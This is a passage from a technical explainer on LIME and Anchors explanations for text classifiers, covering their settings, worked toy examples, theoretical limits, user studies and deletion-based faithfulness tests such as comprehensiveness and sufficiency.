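According to the documentation of the official LIME package, the coefficients refer by default to class 1, whatever the classifier predicted. Numbering starts at zero, so in a sentiment classifier with the classes "negative" and "positive", a positive coefficient counts towards "positive" even when the predicted label is "negative". With three or more classes, the default explanation may concern a class that the classifier did not predict. Users can instead request the most probable class, or several classes without extra model calls, because the classifier returns all the probabilities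 at once and LIME fits a separate surrogate to each.

### The toy classifier

The toy classifier from the first section accepts only the words "not" and "good", so its input "not good" has just four versions. For simplicity, this example counts each version once and weights them equally, whereas LIME would sample some versions far more often than others and weight them differently.

With equal weights and no penalty, a word's coefficient is the average probability when the word is kept minus the average when it is deleted. For "not", this is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 − (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = −0.4. For "good", it is (0.2 + 0.9)/2 − (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = +0.1. The intercept is 0.65.

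| Text | Classifier | Surrogate | Classifier minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.20 | 0.65 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.35 | −0.15 |
| good | 0.90 | 0.65 + 0.1 = 0.75 | +0.15 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.65 − 0.4 = 0.25 | +0.15 |
| (empty text) | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.15 |

The surrogate gets the direction of both words roughly right but gives "not good" a probability of 0.35 instead of 0.20. The error arises because the two words interact. "Good" raises the probability by 0.4 on its own but lowers it by 0.2 after "not", and the surrogate uses the average, +0.1, in both cases. More perturbed texts would not help, since the four versions already cover every possible input.

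### What the coefficients converge to

LIME's coefficients vary from run to run, but Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, as the sample grows, they converge to values that depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings. The proof can require a very large sample. Their analysis covers the default method except for the step that selects which words to show.

For a long text and a very wide bandwidth, the limit has a simple form, which Lopardo and colleagues used in their comparison with attention. Let Eⱼ be the classifier's average probability over perturbed texts that keep word j, and let Ē be the average of these numbers over all the words in the text. Then

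βⱼ ≈ 3 × (Eⱼ − Ē)

A word gets a large coefficient if texts that keep it score higher than texts that keep a typical word. Suppose a long review contains "not" and "good" and the classifier ignores every other word, so its probabilities are those of the toy classifier. The average probability is then 0.433 over texts that keep "good", 0.267 over texts that keep "not", and 0.400 over texts that keep any other particular word. The coefficients are therefore 3 × (0.433 − 0.400) = +0.1 for "good" and 3 × (0.267 − 0.400) = −0.4 for "not", as in the simplified calculation.

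Mardaoui and Garreau draw three further results from the limit.

If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs, apart from sampling noise. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. Likewise, the two probabilities in a two-class problem always sum to one, so the coefficients for one class are those for the other with the signs reversed.

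LIME also finds the words that a simple rule uses. Mardaoui and Garreau tested a rule that returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. On a review with 35 distinct words, these three words got clearly positive coefficients and the rest got coefficients near zero. The results of 100 runs with default settings matched the theory. For a long text and a very wide bandwidth, the formulas give about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two. Words that only matter in combination get smaller coefficients, so a word can have a low coefficient even if deleting it would change the label. If a rule requires two words together, each gets about 0.5, and if it requires three, each gets about 0.3.

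The third result concerns linear models that use TF-IDF values, a common way to turn a text into numbers before neural networks took over. TF-IDF stands for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It is high for a word that occurs often in a text but in few other texts. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau analysed, a word that occurs m times gets the value

m × (log((N + 1)/(Nⱼ + 1)) + 1)

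where N is the number of texts in the collection, Nⱼ is the number that contain the word, and the logarithm is natural. A final step divides all the values for a text by the square root of the sum of their squares. In a collection of 999 reviews, a word that occurs in every review has a factor of 1 in the brackets, while a word found in only nine has a factor of 5.6.

A linear model multiplies each TF-IDF value by a learned weight and adds the products. For such a model, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately 1.36 × (the model's weight) × (the word's TF-IDF value). If "dreadful" has a weight of −2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.3 in a review, its coefficient is about −0.82, although its actual contribution to the score is −0.6. The factor exceeds one because deleting other words reduces the sum of squares used in TF-IDF's final division. This raises a word's value by about 22% on average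 across the perturbed texts that keep it. The factor is nearly the same for all words, so it doesn't change their ranking.

Mardaoui and Garreau derived 1.36 for a very wide bandwidth, but the value also matched 100 runs at the default bandwidth on a text with 29 distinct words. These results are reassuring about models that people can already read. A transformer is much less linear, and the theorem guarantees only that its LIME coefficients have a limit, which may still describe the model badly.

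### Bandwidth and the sign of a word

The bandwidth sets how far from the original text LIME looks. This table shows the weight of a perturbed text at three settings.

| Share of distinct words deleted | ν = 0.1 (10 in the code) | ν = 0.25 (default, 25) | ν = 1 (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 75% | below 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
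| 100% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.61 |

A narrow bandwidth gives weight only to texts close to the original, while a wide one weights nearly empty texts almost as heavily as nearly complete ones. Changing the bandwidth can reverse the sign of a word's coefficient. The next table shows the coefficients for the long review in which only "not" and "good" matter. They are approximate limits for a large sample, calculated from Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas.

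| Bandwidth ν | Coefficient of "not" | Coefficient of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | −0.70 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | −0.58 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 (default) | −0.48 | +0.02 |
| 1 | −0.41 | +0.09 |
| very wide | −0.40 | +0.10 |

Texts close to the original almost always contain "not", so "good" appears in them mostly as part of "not good", where it lowers the probability. Many texts further away have lost "not", and in these "good" raises the probability. Both signs are correct. The narrow setting describes the effect of "good" in this review, and the wide one describes its average effect over many fragments of the review. At the default setting, the two effects almost cancel, and a reader could conclude that the classifier ignores "good".

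Mardaoui and Garreau found such a reversal in one of their experiments, where the coefficient of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The guide to another implementation, ELI5's *LIME*, also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations.

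A very narrow bandwidth is also risky, because few perturbed texts then get much weight and random variation grows. It is better to fit the surrogate at several bandwidths and compare the results. This needs no extra model calls, because the bandwidth affects only the weights, and the official package has a function that accepts stored texts, model outputs and distances. If a word's coefficient changes sign between bandwidths of 0.1 and 1, the word's effect probably depends on other words, and any report of the coefficient should include the bandwidth.

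### Sample count and number of words shown

Each perturbed text requires one model call, so users of slow or expensive classifiers are tempted to use fewer samples. Too small a sample usually shows up as a different ranking of the words on a second run. A less visible effect is that the coefficients move closer to zero, because the ridge penalty stays the same when the sample shrinks. In a long text, the penalty reduces them by about 0.2% with 5,000 perturbed texts, but by 10% or more with 100. Coefficients from runs with different sample counts are therefore not strictly comparable.

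The number of words shown can change the coefficients, because LIME first selects that many words and then fits the surrogate again using only those. Ribeiro and colleagues selected them with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The current package chooses the method by the number of words requested. For up to six, it adds words one at a time, keeping the one that most improves the fit. For more than six, it fits all the words and keeps those with the largest coefficients. Asking for seven words instead of six can therefore change the first six entries as well as adding a seventh.

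The second fit matters because the words in LIME's sample are correlated. LIME draws a random number of deletions for each sampled text, so any two words tend to be kept or deleted together. With a very wide bandwidth, the correlation between any two words in a long text is about 1/3. The coefficient of a word kept in the explanation therefore includes some of the effect of the words left out. In the long review with "not" and "good", showing only "not" changes its coefficient from −0.40 to −0.37.

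Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of words because long explanations are hard to read, but too low a limit can leave out real influences and distort the rest. If the surrogate's fit improves markedly when the limit rises from ten words to twenty, then ten were too few. This check also needs no new model calls.

### Deleting words or masking them

By default, LIME treats a text as a set of words and ignores their positions. In "not good, not bad", it deletes both occurrences of "not" together and reports one coefficient for them, although one makes the text more negative and the other more positive. The package also has a setting that treats each occurrence separately and replaces it with a placeholder instead of deleting it. The documentation recommends this setting only for classifiers that use word order, which include practically all transformers.

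Deleting a word closes the gap and can produce a new phrase. Removing "only" from "not only good" leaves "not good", so "only" gets credit for preventing a negation. A placeholder keeps the other words in their places, but it also influences the classifier. The package's default placeholder is "UNKWORDZ", a made-up word that a transformer would normally split into meaningless pieces. Users can replace it with the mask token used in the model's training. Lopardo and colleagues showed that the choice matters because LIME measures each word's effect relative to whatever replaces it.

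If the classifier confidently labels a text made up entirely of placeholders, that is a sign of a bad placeholder. The corresponding test for deletion is to run the classifier on the empty text. Computing the explanation with both placeholders and deletion is also useful, because a word that ranks high only under deletion may do so because of phrases that the deletion created.

The way the package splits words can cause a similar problem. It cuts the text at every character other than a letter, digit or underscore, so "isn't" becomes "isn" and "t". In a review that contains "isn't" and "can't", LIME deletes both instances of "t" together and may report "t" as an important word. A user who sees such fragments can supply a different splitting rule.

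Other software uses the name LIME for versions with different defaults:

- ferret, a library for comparing explanation methods, replaces words with a mask token and uses at most 5,000 perturbed texts.
- DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* shows that this library calls the official package but turns on the placeholder setting.
- Interpreto generates only 100 perturbed texts and alters each word with a probability of 0.5. In a long text, about half the words are then missing from nearly every copy, whereas the official package also produces copies that are almost complete. By default, it also fits the surrogate to the classifier's raw scores, so the coefficients are not changes in probability.

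A published LIME explanation should therefore name the software and its settings as well as the method.

### Checking the fit of the surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbed texts and showing users the result. The official package calculates two such numbers. The first is R², the share of the variation in the classifier's answers that the surrogate reproduces, with each text counted according to its weight. The second is the surrogate's prediction for the original text, which the user can compare with the classifier's. In the toy calculation, R² is 0.65, and the two predictions are 0.35 and 0.20.

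According to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), the causes of a poor fit include perturbed texts that represent the surroundings of the original badly and a surrogate that is too simple. Changing the bandwidth or the way LIME removes words may help with the first cause. For the second, Ribeiro and colleagues' framework allows other surrogates, such as short decision trees, which can represent "good, unless preceded by 'not'", though the standard text explanation remains linear.

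A high R² does not guarantee a good explanation. ELI5's guide warns that the perturbed texts may be too uniform, or that nearly all of them may have so little weight that the surrogate describes a tiny and uninteresting area. When the toy classifier is explained with the actual sampling and default settings, about half of the 5,000 copies of "not good" are empty and have a weight of 0.0003. Almost all the rest are "not" or "good", with a weight of 0.50, and the original appears just once. The surrogate fits "not" and "good" almost perfectly, so R² is about 0.998. But it gives "not good" a probability of 0.57, while the classifier gives it 0.20, so they fall on opposite sides of the 0.5 cut-off. Such an extreme failure requires a very short text, but it is a good reason to check the surrogate's prediction for the original text as well as R².

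The most direct check, used in the newsgroup example, is to subtract the coefficients of the top two or three words from the classifier's probability, then delete those words from the text and run the classifier once more. If the new probability is far from the result of the subtraction, the coefficients don't describe how those words act together in this text.

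## Anchors: searching for words that keep the prediction fixed

LIME doesn't specify which texts its coefficients apply to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels "This movie is not bad" positive. LIME gives "not" a positive coefficient in that sentence, but a reader who expects "not" to have the same effect in "not good" will be wrong. Their later method, Anchors, avoids this mistake because the anchor "not" and "bad" applies only to texts that contain both words.

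### Precision and coverage

An anchor's precision is the share of perturbed texts containing its words that get the original label. Write f for the classifier, x for the original text and z for a random perturbed text. The precision of an anchor A is then

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z contains A)

An anchor usually needs a precision of at least 0.95. The complete text always meets this requirement as an anchor, because a copy with no changes keeps its label, but it would apply to almost no other text. The method therefore has to favour small sets of words. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a short forerunner of the Anchors paper, looks for the shortest anchor with the required precision. The 2018 version looks for the one with the highest coverage, meaning it applies to the most perturbed texts.

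In practice, the shortest anchor nearly always has the highest coverage. The standard software keeps each word that isn't in the anchor with probability 1/2, so a given word survives in half of all perturbed texts, a given pair in a quarter, and a set of k words in 1/2ᵏ.

Coverage calculated this way depends only on the anchor's length, so "the" and "flashy" would both score 0.5. *A Sea of Words* instead defines coverage as the share of real texts in a collection that contain the anchor. This is how the four-word anchor from the first section could have a coverage of 12%, when the formula gives about 6%. A coverage figure means little unless readers know which definition the software used.

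### The search

A text of 20 words has more than a million possible anchors, too many to test one by one. The 2018 algorithm builds them up from nothing:

1. Start with an empty set, which every perturbed text satisfies.
2. Form new candidates by adding one more word to each set kept so far. In the first round, every word in the text is a candidate.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by generating perturbed texts that contain it and running the classifier on them. Keep the ten best.
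4. For each of these ten, continue sampling until it is clear whether the precision is above or below 0.95.
5. If any candidates pass, return the one with the highest coverage. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The full algorithm keeps searching after step 5 for an anchor with higher coverage, but adding words can only lower coverage, so longer sets rarely qualify.

Step 3 could waste many model calls, because a few samples are enough to rule out a poor candidate, while telling two good ones apart may take hundreds. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate is a machine, and each play is one model call that scores 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes.

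Anchors uses an algorithm called KL-LUCB, which maintains a range of plausible precisions for every candidate. To find the best candidate, it repeatedly draws one more perturbed text for the current leader and one for the rival with the highest upper bound. It stops when the rival's upper bound is no more than 0.1 above the leader's lower bound. For example, if the leader's precision is probably between 0.80 and 0.96 and no rival's is likely to exceed 0.85, more sampling could gain little. A version of the same procedure finds the ten best candidates. The ranges are based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They are narrower near 0 and 1 than ranges from the simpler Hoeffding bounds used in the 2016 forerunner, which helps because good anchors have precisions close to 1.

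Step 4 sets a demanding standard. Even if the label never changes, it takes 59 perturbed texts to be 95% confident that a candidate's precision exceeds 0.95, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A candidate whose true precision is 0.96 needs far more.

Alibi, an explanation library from the company Seldon, searches less thoroughly. By default, it keeps only one candidate per round, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module*. With a single candidate, the search cannot undo a badly chosen first word. Alibi also uses a tolerance of 0.15 and 90% confidence, where the 2018 paper used 0.1 and 95%. Faster variants include *MAnchors* (2025), which reuses rules found earlier.

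According to Alibi's documentation, an empty anchor means the label hardly ever changes whatever happens to the words, which is typical of classifiers trained on data where one class is much more common than the others. A very long anchor suggests that the text lies close to the boundary between two labels. An anchor's length also depends on the precision threshold. *ReasonX* (2026) found that requiring higher precision made anchors longer and lowered their coverage, though its tests used tabular data (spreadsheet rows) rather than texts.

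### The toy classifier

The toy classifier from the first section labels "not good" negative. It accepts only the words "not" and "good", so this calculation deletes words instead of replacing them. Each word outside the anchor has a 50% chance of staying.

| Candidate anchor | Possible perturbed texts | Their labels | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | not good, good, not, (empty text) | negative, positive, negative, negative | 0.75 |
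| not | not good, not | negative, negative | 1.0 |
| good | not good, good | negative, positive | 0.5 |

The search returns "not". Keeping "good" is worse than keeping nothing, because the classifier labels only one version positive, "good" on its own.

Anchors only checks the label, so the anchor would be the same if the probability for "not" were 0.01 or 0.49 instead of 0.4. However, the anchor does depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3 instead of 0.5, "not" alone would count as positive, and only the complete text "not good" would keep the negative label. The anchor would then contain both words, although the classifier's probabilities, and therefore LIME's coefficients, would be unchanged. This matters for systems like the human rights classifier described earlier, whose developers chose a separate cut-off for each article.

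An anchor can also fail on other real texts that contain it, because its precision is measured only on altered copies of one text. If the text is just "good", the classifier labels it positive and the anchor is "good", with a precision of 1.0. The text "not good" then satisfies two perfect anchors with opposite labels. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely and suggest raising the precision threshold if one occurs. That would not help here, because the altered copies came from a text without "not", so the search never tested the anchor "good" on "not good".

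### What replaces the missing words

The 2018 paper describes replacing each missing word with a similar one of the same part of speech, which keeps the perturbed texts coherent and equally long. According to *A Sea of Words*, the official package instead replaces words with the placeholder "UNK" by default, but can use the language model BERT to fill the gaps with words that suit the context. The package's developers recommend using BERT.

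The kind of replacement can change the anchor completely. Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* uses several kinds to explain one negative prediction, for the text "visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification". The classifier is a logistic regression, a linear model that here uses only word counts.

| Replacement | Anchor | Estimated precision |
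|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | flashy | 0.99 |
| Similar words | exercise, vapid | 0.99 |
| Similar words, limited to the 20 closest | exercise, flashy | 1.00 |
| Language model, filling all gaps at once | exercise, flashy, opaque | 0.95 |
| Language model, filling one gap at a time | flashy, exercise, vapid | 0.96 |

Random variation may explain part of the difference, since each row comes from a single run. But anchors also tend to be longer with a language model because it can insert praise, which the anchor needs more negative words to outweigh. Several of the perturbed texts that flipped to positive contained "enjoyable" or "imaginative". A placeholder adds little or nothing to a word count, so one negative word can be enough to decide the label.

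*A Sea of Words* reports the same tendency for a small neural network on 50 restaurant reviews, where replacing words with BERT gave longer anchors and took ten times as long as using placeholders. The extra time is probably worth it for a transformer, which may react unpredictably to a text in which half the words are placeholders. With either method, the user should read some of the perturbed texts, as this quickly shows whether the replacements make sense. Alibi returns examples that kept the label and examples that changed it.

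### Words that disappear when repeated

LIME normally deletes all occurrences of a word together, whereas Anchors keeps or removes each one separately. With Anchors, a word that appears many times is therefore unlikely to disappear completely. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau prove that this can leave an essential word out of the explanation.

Their example is a rule that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". Suppose "good" occurs once and "very" occurs m times. The anchor "good" fails only if every "very" is replaced, which happens with probability 1/2ᵐ, so its precision is 1 − 1/2ᵐ.

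| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of the anchor "good" | Shortest anchor that reaches 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | very, good |
| 2 | 0.75 | very, good |
| 3 | 0.875 | very, good |
| 4 | 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375 | very, good |
| 5 | 1 − 1/32 = 0.969 | good |

When a review contains "very" five times, the word drops out of the anchor, although the rule still requires it. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau ran the official software 100 times on each version of a review and found the same switch between four and five occurrences, with some variation from sampling. A stricter threshold would only postpone the switch, for example to the seventh occurrence at 0.99.

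A reader who sees only "good" may conclude that any similar review with "good" would be classified as positive, but without "very" the prediction would be negative. To guard against this, one can take each word that occurs at least five times and is missing from the anchor, delete all its occurrences, and run the classifier again. This takes only one extra model call per word.

### Anchors on linear models

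In a linear model, each word's influence is known, so one can check whether Anchors finds the right words. *A Sea of Words* analyses linear classifiers that use TF-IDF values without the final division described in the section on LIME. Each occurrence of a word then adds a fixed amount to the score, equal to the model's weight for the word multiplied by the word's inverse document frequency (IDF), which is larger for rarer words. The classifier predicts "positive" if the score is above zero.

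For long texts and anchors of no more than half the text, the analysis shows that words enter a positive prediction's anchor from the highest value of this product down, until the precision reaches the threshold. Words that count against the label are left out. If the top word occurs several times, the next word is added only if the precision is still below the threshold once all of the top word's occurrences are in the anchor.

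An invented review with four words that matter shows the effect of the IDF:

| Word | Model's weight | IDF | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| friendly | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| slow | −1 | 4 | −4 |

The score is 3 + 2 + 1 − 4 = 2, so the label is positive. No single word is enough to guarantee that label. "Superb" and "friendly" each have a precision of 0.75, because the label can flip when "slow" remains and other positive words don't. Together they contribute 5, which outweighs "slow" in every case, so their precision is 1.0. Replacing either of them with "good" lowers the precision to 0.75. The anchor therefore omits "good", which has the largest weight in the model but adds little to the score because it is so common that its IDF is low.

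Tests on real reviews support the theory mainly where predictions are uncertain. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau trained logistic models on three sets of reviews and ran Anchors ten times on each text labelled positive. They compared each anchor with the same number of words with the highest products, using the Jaccard index, the number of words in both sets divided by the number of distinct words across the two.

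| Reviews | All positive predictions | Probability below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| IMDB films | 0.32 | 0.59 |

When the classifier is confident, many different short anchors reach the threshold, and the software picks among them at random.

For feed-forward neural networks, which also took TF-IDF values as input, they compared the anchors with the model's gradients instead of its weights. The average agreement was between 0.45 and 0.76, depending on the network and the dataset. This suggests that anchors can follow a network's gradients fairly closely, but these networks ignore word order, so the result is weak evidence about transformers.

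The approximate search also makes errors that a complete search would avoid. If a word has no effect on a classifier's output, the shortest anchor never contains it. But when Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau set the weight of "indie" to zero in a logistic model and ran the official software 100 times, "indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors.

### LIME and Anchors on the same rules

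Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, ran LIME and Anchors 100 times on reviews that simple, known classifiers had labelled positive. The table gives the typical results.

| Classifier answers "positive" if | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| the review contains "good" | large coefficient for "good" | good |
| it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad" | largest for "good", smaller and equal for "not" and "bad" | good |
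| it contains "very" and "good" ("very" occurs four times) | equal for both words | very, good |
| the same rule ("very" occurs five times) | equal for both words | good |
| a logistic model with weights +5 for "good" and −1 for "love" says so | positive for "good", negative for "love" | good |

LIME recovers all the words that each classifier uses, and repetition does not affect it. Anchors gives the same explanation for the first two rules, so a reader could not tell them apart. This is correct by its own definition, because "good" alone guarantees the label under both rules. But if someone deleted "good" to test the explanation, the second classifier would still predict "positive", since "not" and "bad" are also sufficient.

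Repeating a word can change which part of a rule appears to matter. Lopardo and Garreau used a rule that accepts texts containing both "not" and "bad" or both "very" and "good", and changed only the number of times "very" occurred. LIME still gave all four words the same weight, but the anchors changed because "good" alone became sufficient once "very" was repeated enough times.

They also tested both methods on logistic models trained on real reviews, comparing the words each method selected with those that contributed most to the score. The average Jaccard index for Anchors was 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDB, and LIME did better. But the comparison favours LIME, because it measures a word's contribution as weight times TF-IDF value, which is close to what LIME's coefficients measure for a linear model. Anchors instead looks for a small set of words that is enough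 to fix the label, so its lower scores mainly show that an anchor shouldn't be read as a list of the most important words.

### What a rule tells that coefficients don't

An anchor can show that a prediction depends on a combination of words. LIME has to divide the effect of "not bad" between two coefficients, whereas an anchor containing "not" and "bad" shows that the prediction requires both. An anchor is also a rule that readers can apply without arithmetic, and they can easily recognise a text that breaks it as an exception.

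This makes some faults easy to see. *Nothing Else Matters* explains a system that answers questions about pictures. The system answers "banana" when asked what the moustache in one picture is made of, and the anchor is the single word "What". It gives the same answer when asked what the ground or the bed is made of. A large coefficient for "What" would also look suspicious, but it would not show that nearly every question with that word gets the same answer.

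LIME's coefficients show how strongly each word counts and which words count against the label, but an anchor shows neither. Sarpong and Commey treat Anchors as a boundary case in their survey because its output contains no score for any word. An anchor also doesn't identify other sets of words that would have been sufficient.

Anchors are least useful close to the boundary between two labels. In an example from the 2018 paper, a model predicts with a probability of 0.57 that a man earns more than $50,000 a year. The anchor consists of nine of the twelve facts about him, including his age group, race and occupation. It shows that almost any change could flip the prediction, but it applies to almost no one else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be the better choice in such cases.

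A more general objection is that an anchor with a precision of 0.95 may rule out very little about how the classifier labels other texts. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could label a random sample of other inputs. It proves, for tabular data, that anchors are informative about shallow decision trees but not about trees of unlimited depth. A deep enough tree can assign any labels to a finite set of points and still keep those points within the 5% of exceptions that the anchor allows. An anchor without exceptions would rule this out, but no finite number of perturbed texts can establish that there are none. Classifiers used in practice are not arbitrarily complicated, so the theorem doesn't make anchors worthless, but an anchor supports conclusions about other texts only if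 there is also some reason to think that the classifier behaves simply near the text being explained.

### Tests with people

In an experiment in the 2018 paper, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course predicted a model's output for new cases, before and after seeing LIME explanations or anchors. They could answer "I don't know". Two tasks used tabular data, one about income and one about whether released prisoners would be arrested again. The other two used questions about a picture. None of the four tasks was text classification. This table gives the results after one explanation.

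| Task | Correct without explanation | LIME: answered | LIME: correct when answering | Anchors: answered | Anchors: correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 43.1% | 100.0% |
| Rearrest | 83.1% | 55.4% | 98.1% | 24.6% | 97.8% |
| Picture 1 | 61.5% | 71.5% | 57.5% | 31.9% | 93.0% |
| Picture 2 | 68.4% | 54.2% | 76.3% | 27.3% | 98.9% |

With anchors, the students were nearly always right when they answered, but they answered much less often. On the income task, they gave roughly 61 correct and 28 wrong answers per 100 cases with LIME, and 43 correct and none wrong with anchors. They also answered faster with anchors, in 13.0 seconds instead of 28.5 on that task, and 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors. The advantage was less consistent after a second explanation. On the income task, accuracy was then 87.4% with anchors and 89.9% with LIME.

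Anchors therefore helped people recognise when they didn't know the answer, which is useful when a wrong guess is worse than no answer. An experiment that requires an answer every time removes this benefit. Hase and Bansal (*Evaluating Explainable AI*, 2020) ran such an experiment with 32 undergraduates. In one task, the students predicted how a neural network would label excerpts from film reviews. The researchers used different texts for the explanations and the test, and balanced the network's correct and incorrect predictions so that students could not succeed by guessing the true label.

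On text, students predicted 62.7% of the labels correctly beforehand. Anchors raised this by 1.7 percentage points and LIME by 1.0, but both margins of error exceeded nine points, so either method could have raised accuracy by up to about eleven points or lowered it by about eight. On tabular data, LIME raised accuracy by a statistically significant 11.3 points. The 5.0-point gain from Anchors was not significant.

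## Testing whether an explanation reflects the classifier

Most tests of faithfulness change the text and check whether the classifier reacts as the explanation implies. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets and measures for explanations, propose two such tests. Comprehensiveness removes the highlighted words and measures how far the probability of the predicted class drops. Sufficiency keeps only the highlighted words and measures the same drop. Writing p for the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted,

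comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because a large drop in the predicted probability when its words are removed means that the classifier relied on them. Its sufficiency should be low, despite the name, because a small drop when only those words are kept means that they were enough for the prediction.

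The toy classifier from the first section gives "not good" a 0.8 probability of being negative. It gives "good" 0.1, "not" 0.6 and the empty text 0.5.

| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| good | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |
| not, good | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |

"Not" scores well on both tests. Removing it takes away most of the probability of "negative", and the classifier still predicts "negative" when "not" is the only word left. Highlighting both words gives perfect sufficiency because no words are left out. Longer explanations have an advantage on this test, so a fair comparison uses the same number of words for each method. Adding "good" to the highlighted words lowers comprehensiveness from 0.7 to 0.3. When only "not" is removed, the remaining "good" raises the probability of "positive",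 and removing both words eliminates this effect.

The tests can also give conflicting results for good reason. Suppose the insult filter from the section on LIME gives any message with "idiot" or "moron" a 0.95 probability of being abusive and every other message 0.05. For a message with both insults, highlighting only "idiot" gives a sufficiency of 0, which is ideal, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which is the worst score short of a negative one. Highlighting both insults raises comprehensiveness to 0.9. An anchor would normally contain one insult and LIME would mark both, so LIME scores higher on comprehensiveness here even though the anchor meets the definition of an anchor.

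Neither score means much without a baseline, because both also depend on the text. If a review repeats its verdict in every sentence, almost any small set of words is sufficient and no small set is necessary. Running the same tests on the same number of randomly chosen words shows how much of each score is due to the text.

### Texts unlike anything in the training data

The main objection to deletion tests is that they give the classifier texts unlike those it was trained on. When half the words in a review are deleted, the predicted probability may drop because those words mattered, or only because the classifier behaves erratically on incomplete text.

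*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why this is worse than ordinary noise. Training determines how a network treats normal texts but not fragments, so its outputs on fragments depend partly on its design and on the random numbers with which training began. Two copies of a classifier can therefore classify every complete review the same way and still get different explanations, for reasons unrelated to what they learned from the data.

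The objection applies to LIME and Anchors as well as to the tests, because both methods build their explanations from the classifier's predictions on texts with many words missing or replaced. A good score on a deletion test may therefore show only that the method and the test used the same kind of odd text. Attention weights come from the intact text, but checking them by deletion raises the same objection.

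Hase, Xie and Bansal compared five ways of hiding a word:

- deleting it and closing the gap
- replacing it with the mask token
- replacing its list of numbers with zeros
- setting the attention weights on it to zero, which leaves the other words in their positions
- filling the gap with ten words suggested by a language model and averaging the predictions.

Some of these techniques disturbed the classifiers more than others. Averaging over suggested words was also more than ten times slower than the rest, according to the paper's supplement. The paper used attention blocking to compare explanation methods.

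Their main remedy instead changes how the classifier is trained. They added a copy of each training text with randomly chosen tokens hidden, under the same label, so that the classifier also saw incomplete texts during training. This lowered accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. The table shows how this training affected the test scores of BERT classifiers on 500 short film-review sentences. The scores are in percentage points of probability, and the last row comes from trying every possible set of words.

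| | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, trained with hidden tokens | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, trained with hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.0 | 5.9 | 52.4 | 45.8 |
| Anchors | 3.4 | 17.7 | 30.0 | 24.2 |
| Best possible | −0.9 | 2.7 | 56.3 | 49.3 |

Every score is worse after the new training, including the best possible one. Hase, Xie and Bansal argue that the ordinary classifiers' better scores partly reflect accidental behaviour on fragments, so they do not show that those classifiers are easier to explain.

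Hiding random tokens during training does not reproduce the particular texts that an explanation method generates, and training on those texts could require up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. Retraining also produces a different classifier, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one, especially one they access through a commercial interface. That person can at least run the deletion test twice, once deleting words and once replacing them with mask tokens. If the two versions rank the explanations differently, the result depends on how the words were hidden as well as on the explanations.

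*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a software package for comparing explanation methods, uses a gentler version of the tests. Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency randomly erase some of the numbers that represent a word instead of removing the whole word, and the word's importance score determines how many are erased. The text keeps its length and most words remain partly represented, but a word with half its numbers erased is still not natural input.

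### What the words lose when they stand alone

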